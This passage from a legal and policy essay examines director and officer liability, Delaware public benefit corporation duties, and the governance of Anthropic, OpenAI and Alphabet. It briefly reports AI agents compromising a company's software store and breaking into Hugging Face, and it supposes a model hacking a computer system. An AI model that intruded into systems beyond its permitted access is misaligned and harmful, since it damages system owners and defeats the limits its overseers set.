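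A chief executive who reads a warning and personally orders the release of a model without the precaution might be in a similar position. An officer who never heard the warning would be much safer, and so might a director who only approved the year's budget. The victim would also have to prove that this person's decision caused the harm, which is difficult when hundreds of people worked on the model. Plaintiffs have tried to hold individuals liable, including Character.AI's founders in *Garcia*, but that case settled before trial.

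Strict liability for the developer would probably not make its officers strictly liable, because the company carries on the dangerous activity. It could also make suits against officers less common. If victims can recover from the company without proving fault, they have little reason to find out which executives ignored warnings, unless the company cannot pay.

Officers' usual protections are weakest in that situation. A charter waiver covers claims by the company and its shareholders, but not claims by victims. The company's promise to pay an officer's damages is worth little once the company is bankrupt, and D&O insurance doesn't normally cover bodily injury. The company's general liability policy often covers its officers too, but they would share its limit with the company, and the policy may now exclude AI. An officer who took part in a fatal release could therefore owe damages that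 nobody else will pay. Victims would recover little from one person's savings, but the risk of personal liability might influence the decision to release more than the risk of a derivative suit does.

### Petrin's argument from outside to inside

No Delaware court has yet said how the oversight duty applies to AI. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, proposes that boards look for guidance in lawsuits that outsiders bring against companies over AI. He groups these suits by whether the AI gave people information, created a risk of harm or took over a decision. In all three groups, he finds that courts examined the company's conduct, such as how it designed and supervised the system, rather than whether the AI itself had done wrong. Directors can learn from these cases which harms to expect and which precautions a court will look for.

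Lawsuits can also be red flags, the lawyers' term for warnings that directors must not ignore. After the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would now do about it. Petrin thinks a board would struggle to defend doing nothing about harms that people have already sued over, especially if they won.

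This argument is most convincing for the company that lost the case. A rival's board could point to Citigroup, where directors escaped liability despite public signs of trouble because none of those signs revealed misconduct at the bank. Settlements provide weaker warnings than verdicts, and most AI cases settle. There will be no earlier lawsuits to warn directors about a new kind of catastrophe.

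Incidents inside a company are a better warning to its board than another company's trial. OpenAI's agents, for example, had already compromised OpenAI's own software store before the break-in at Hugging Face. A board that learned of such incidents and consciously did nothing would face a greater risk of liability than one that had only read about the trial. A board with no way of learning about them would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's, which was accused of having no system for monitoring food safety.

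Petrin's method also works better with negligence than with strict liability. In a negligence ruling, the court explains what the company should have done, and other boards can compare their practices with that. A strict liability ruling may establish only that the model caused the harm. Petrin doubts that strict liability for all AI would be justified, because risks vary so much between uses, but accepts that it may suit particular applications. Frontier models with dangerous abilities could be one such case, and boards would then need another source of guidance, such as a safety statute.

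An AI company's board might well ask a model to summarise hundreds of pages of test results. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on certain experts, but in Petrin's view AI tools are not among them. He cites a 2026 Australian ruling in which the judge accepted that AI could help directors with their board papers but advised caution about using its summaries instead of reading carefully. Caution matters even more if the model is summarising its own test results.

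Petrin expects the personal fault of managers to matter less in the long run because, as AI systems make more decisions, harm will be harder to trace to anyone's mistake. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, he proposes that the company itself owe a duty to use AI safely. Managers, if they remained personally liable at all, would answer mainly for "the organizational systems and safeguards that they put in place". This would help victims who can prove that a company failed but not who in it was to blame, though it would do little for them if the developer could not pay.

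### Caution and written warnings

Personal liability for directors could restore some of the deterrence that limited liability removes. The usual objection is that it would make directors too cautious, because they would bear much of any loss but receive little of any profit.

An outside director might own 0.01% of the $40bn developer, a stake worth $4m, and have $100m elsewhere. The company could release a model that earns $5bn a year and carries the illustrative 1% chance of a $200bn accident. After subtracting the expected harm, the release is worth $3bn a year to society. The director's share of the profit is $500,000 a year. If an accident would take everything she has, her expected loss is $1.04m a year, so she votes against the release. She would vote against it even if the company took the precaution.

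A much smaller personal stake would change her mind about the precaution, which costs her $30,000 a year through her shares and saves her $20,000. If she also had to pay a little over $2m after an accident, she would vote for the precaution and still vote for the release. A legislature could therefore cap what each director owes. If the chance of having to pay were only one in ten, the cap would need to be a little over $20m. The legislature would also have to stop the company and its insurers from paying for her, or her vote would not change.

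Directors may discourage written warnings. Negligence law already gives the company a reason to avoid documenting risks. Personal liability would give executives their own reason, because a memo could be evidence that an executive knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. Managers might then give warnings by phone instead, or not give them at all.

The oversight duty, by contrast, encourages boards to keep records of their safety work. Shareholders can demand to inspect a company's books and records before they sue, and gaps in the minutes were central to *Marchand*. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing ruling that boards should document their safety work in a form they can show to shareholders. Since 2025, Delaware has limited most of these inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers. A board may therefore keep an impressive formal record while the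 frankest warnings stay in private messages.

Strict liability would make a company's records less of a legal threat to it, but an officer who had read a warning would still be at risk. A legislature could stop managers from protecting themselves by keeping warnings unwritten if it required safety staff to report to the board in writing at fixed intervals. A board that knowingly let the reports stop would then be letting the company break the law.

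## Public benefit companies and the bodies that control them

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend $300m a year on the illustrative precaution only if they can say that it serves the shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen a legal form, the public benefit corporation, that lets directors give a different reason. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from the technology over the long term.

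### What the form changes

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* makes this balance a duty. People whom a model might injure are clearly among those affected, but under the same section directors owe them no duty just because they are affected. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2m worth if that is less.

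Anthropic (2026) announced a $965bn valuation for its May funding round, which made 2% of the company worth about $19bn. After the November listing, about 24,000 shares at the offer price would be enough to meet the ownership threshold. A campaign group with a rich donor could afford that, but most accident victims could not.

The rest of Delaware company law still applies. Shareholders keep their limited liability, directors keep their oversight duty, and victims have the same tort claims as against any other company.

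Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit company directors came in July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. The case involved MPower, a lender to international students that was running out of cash. A committee of its directors accepted a rescue from two lenders that could raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued, and Judge Nathan Cook dismissed the case.

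When directors sell control of an ordinary company, they must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot make this their sole aim, because they must also balance other interests. The board of an AI company of this kind could therefore have a good defence if it turned down a higher offer and sold to a buyer with a better safety record.

Cook also applied a safe harbour in section 365, under which directors satisfy their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, explain that Cook read the last condition as a ban on waste, which means giving something away for nothing. The shareholders had to allege facts suggesting that the directors had failed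 one of the conditions. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, so a better-prepared case might go further.

### A board that waits and a board that releases

Suppose the illustrative precaution is a delay. The strictly liable $40bn developer, now a public benefit corporation, holds new models back for extra testing and gives up $300m of profit a year. The delay reduces the shareholders' expected losses by $200m a year and everyone else's by $800m. A shareholder who sues over the net loss to shareholders of $100m a year will almost certainly fail, because the directors considered the decision and the company received some benefit in return.

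An ordinary board would probably win too, but it would have to argue that the delay was good for the business. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controllers of the classified-advertising site craigslist said they wanted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. A Delaware judge struck down one of their defensive measures because directors of a for-profit company may not openly set aside the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. A public benefit corporation's board could write in its minutes that it chose the delay to protect strangers, even though it would cost shareholders money.

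Now suppose the board hears the same warning, discusses it for an afternoon and releases the model without the extra tests. Shareholders gain $100m a year and outsiders lose $800m. The safe harbour probably protects this board too, even though the balance it struck is strange. The release earns money, so it isn't waste, and owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If directors without a conflict fail to balance these interests, that doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so the charter can excuse them from paying damages. Only shareholders can sue, and they gained from the decision.

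A board that had never heard about the danger would be in a weaker position, because the safe harbour protects decisions and this board would not have made one. Its directors could face an oversight claim, and if the company's stated purpose is responsible AI, they could hardly deny that safety is central to its business.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

The law permits either decision, so the outcome depends on who chooses the directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote.

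The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

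The founders' power has limits too. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20bn at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

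The trust influences safety mainly through its choice of directors. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its power to appoint directors also depends on the trustees using it. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). At that point, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break ties.

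Others can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original arrangement, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that lets them vote only on certain matters. The trust is therefore a stronger check on outside investors than on founders who have employees' support.

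Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that if the trust's share passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions would give them the same wide discretion as before.

### OpenAI's foundation and Alphabet's founders

OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and could appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors.

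The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained conditions in return for not opposing OpenAI's plan. On safety and security, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' profits, only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also require precautions or stop a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

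These conditions go further than section 365. OpenAI's directors could not refuse the illustrative precaution merely because it would cost shareholders $100m a year. They could still argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that the company needs the money to pursue its mission. The attorneys general can take action over a breach, but the conditions give accident victims no right to sue. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so one board is less likely to overrule the other.

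Alphabet is an ordinary company. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They could protect a cautious board from impatient investors as effectively as Anthropic's founders could, but the board would have to justify its caution as good for shareholders.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 terms) | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary company |
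| Who chooses directors | Trust chooses four of seven, founders can usually decide the rest | Foundation chooses all | Shareholders, with two founders holding a majority of votes |
| Controllers' financial stake | Trust none, founders about a tenth | About 26% | A little over a tenth |
| What directors weigh on safety | Profit, people affected and purpose | Mission only | Shareholders' interests |

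Liability's influence on the controllers depends partly on their financial stake in the company. A $200bn judgment would cost OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders a great deal, but it would cost the trust nothing because the trust has no right to Anthropic's profits or assets. The trustees therefore gain nothing from a hasty release, but the threat of damages also gives them no financial reason for caution. Their caution has to come from concern for the victims, the company or their own reputations.

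### Whether freedom can replace liability

The case for the public benefit form is strongest when the possible harm is too large for any company to pay for. In the earlier example of a $16tn catastrophe, a precaution that cost $10bn a year saved shareholders only $7.5bn a year. The directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to spend the other $2.5bn a year to protect everyone else.

But nothing makes them do so. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone, apart from measures such as admitting outside evaluators. The following month, the company delayed training its next model, so its directors and managers may be more willing to accept costs than the prospectus suggests. Still, a company with $900bn of computing commitments cannot give up revenue for long, even if its charter permits it.

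A public purpose can also justify haste. Directors might sincerely believe that humanity is safer if their company stays ahead, or that a quick release will save lives through medical research. A court applying the safe harbour would not second-guess them. Glover and Korn add that since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority of shareholders to approve a change back to an ordinary company. Unless the charter sets a stricter rule, a board that no longer wanted the duty to balance interests could therefore propose dropping it without needing a supermajority.

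Victims of the illustrative accident would share the same $40bn whether the developer was an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation. Public benefit status helps them only if the directors use their freedom to take more care before an accident, which is most likely when the people who chose those directors already wanted a careful company.

### Suing the body that chooses the board

Victims who can't collect from the developer might sue the trust or foundation that controls it. Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, appointing the developer's directors would not make the trust or foundation liable unless it had done something wrong itself.

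That reasoning would protect Anthropic's trust better than OpenAI's foundation, because the trust has no authority over releases, while the foundation's safety committee can review a model, order changes and stop the launch. If the committee approved a model despite alarming test results, victims could argue that the foundation was itself negligent. American courts sometimes hold that someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care, particularly if carelessness makes the danger worse or other people rely on the work. The foundation could reply that it only declined to use a veto. No court has settled this question for a body like the foundation, but the risk of a suit could discourage it from supervising closely, as it does parent companies.

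Even a successful claim against the trust or the foundation might recover little. The trust's one share has no economic value. The foundation's main asset in 2025 was its stake in OpenAI, which would lose most of its value in the catastrophe that led to the claim. Any money the foundation had already raised by selling shares could be worth pursuing, but that money would be meant for charity.

Shareholders could instead sue a controlling shareholder, who can owe duties to the company and its other investors. Cook did not decide how those duties apply in a public benefit corporation. His ruling makes it harder to accuse a controlling shareholder of helping directors breach their duties, because directors within the safe harbour have not breached any. Since 2025, Delaware has also protected controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness alone. Any money from such a claim would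 go to the company or its investors unless the company was bankrupt.

### Safety promises in court

AI companies already publish a lot about how careful they are, and those that are public benefit corporations must also give their shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the company's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about how well it has done. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement, but a victim's lawyers could ask for it during a lawsuit.

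A specific promise could help a victim prove negligence. If a developer had promised to test every model's hacking ability before giving it internet access, it could hardly argue after a model broke into a computer system that nobody had thought of the danger or that the test was impractical. Most American courts let a jury consider a company's own safety rules but do not treat a breach as negligence in itself, partly because companies would otherwise write weaker rules. A general commitment to responsible AI would help a victim much less, because it doesn't identify anything the company should have done.

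Customers may be able to sue over a false promise as a breach of warranty or a deceptive practice. A stranger who never relied on the promise usually can't, and can only use it as evidence for another claim.

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's offering are in a better position. If the registration statement was materially misleading about safety, federal securities law could make the company liable to them without proof of fault. They would still need to show a false statement of fact or a misleading omission, and the company's failure to achieve a stated ambition would not be enough. If the company went bankrupt, their claims would rank behind those of accident victims.

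All of these claims are available against Alphabet too, because they depend on what a company has said and not on its legal form. Such claims can make a promise expensive to break. Suppose a developer could pay the illustrative $200bn in full, and courts applying a negligence rule notice a missing precaution 10% of the time. The precaution saves the developer $200m a year, less than the $300m cost. If a public promise raised the chance of discovery to 50%, because victims' lawyers would know what to look for, the precaution would save $1bn a year.

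A developer can avoid that pressure by never promising to take a precaution, or by withdrawing the promise before it stops taking the precaution. Careful companies that describe their precautions in detail would then be exposed to more liability than careless companies that stay vague. A statute could remove the advantage of staying vague by requiring every frontier developer to state whether it takes particular precautions, and to give notice before it stops taking any of them.
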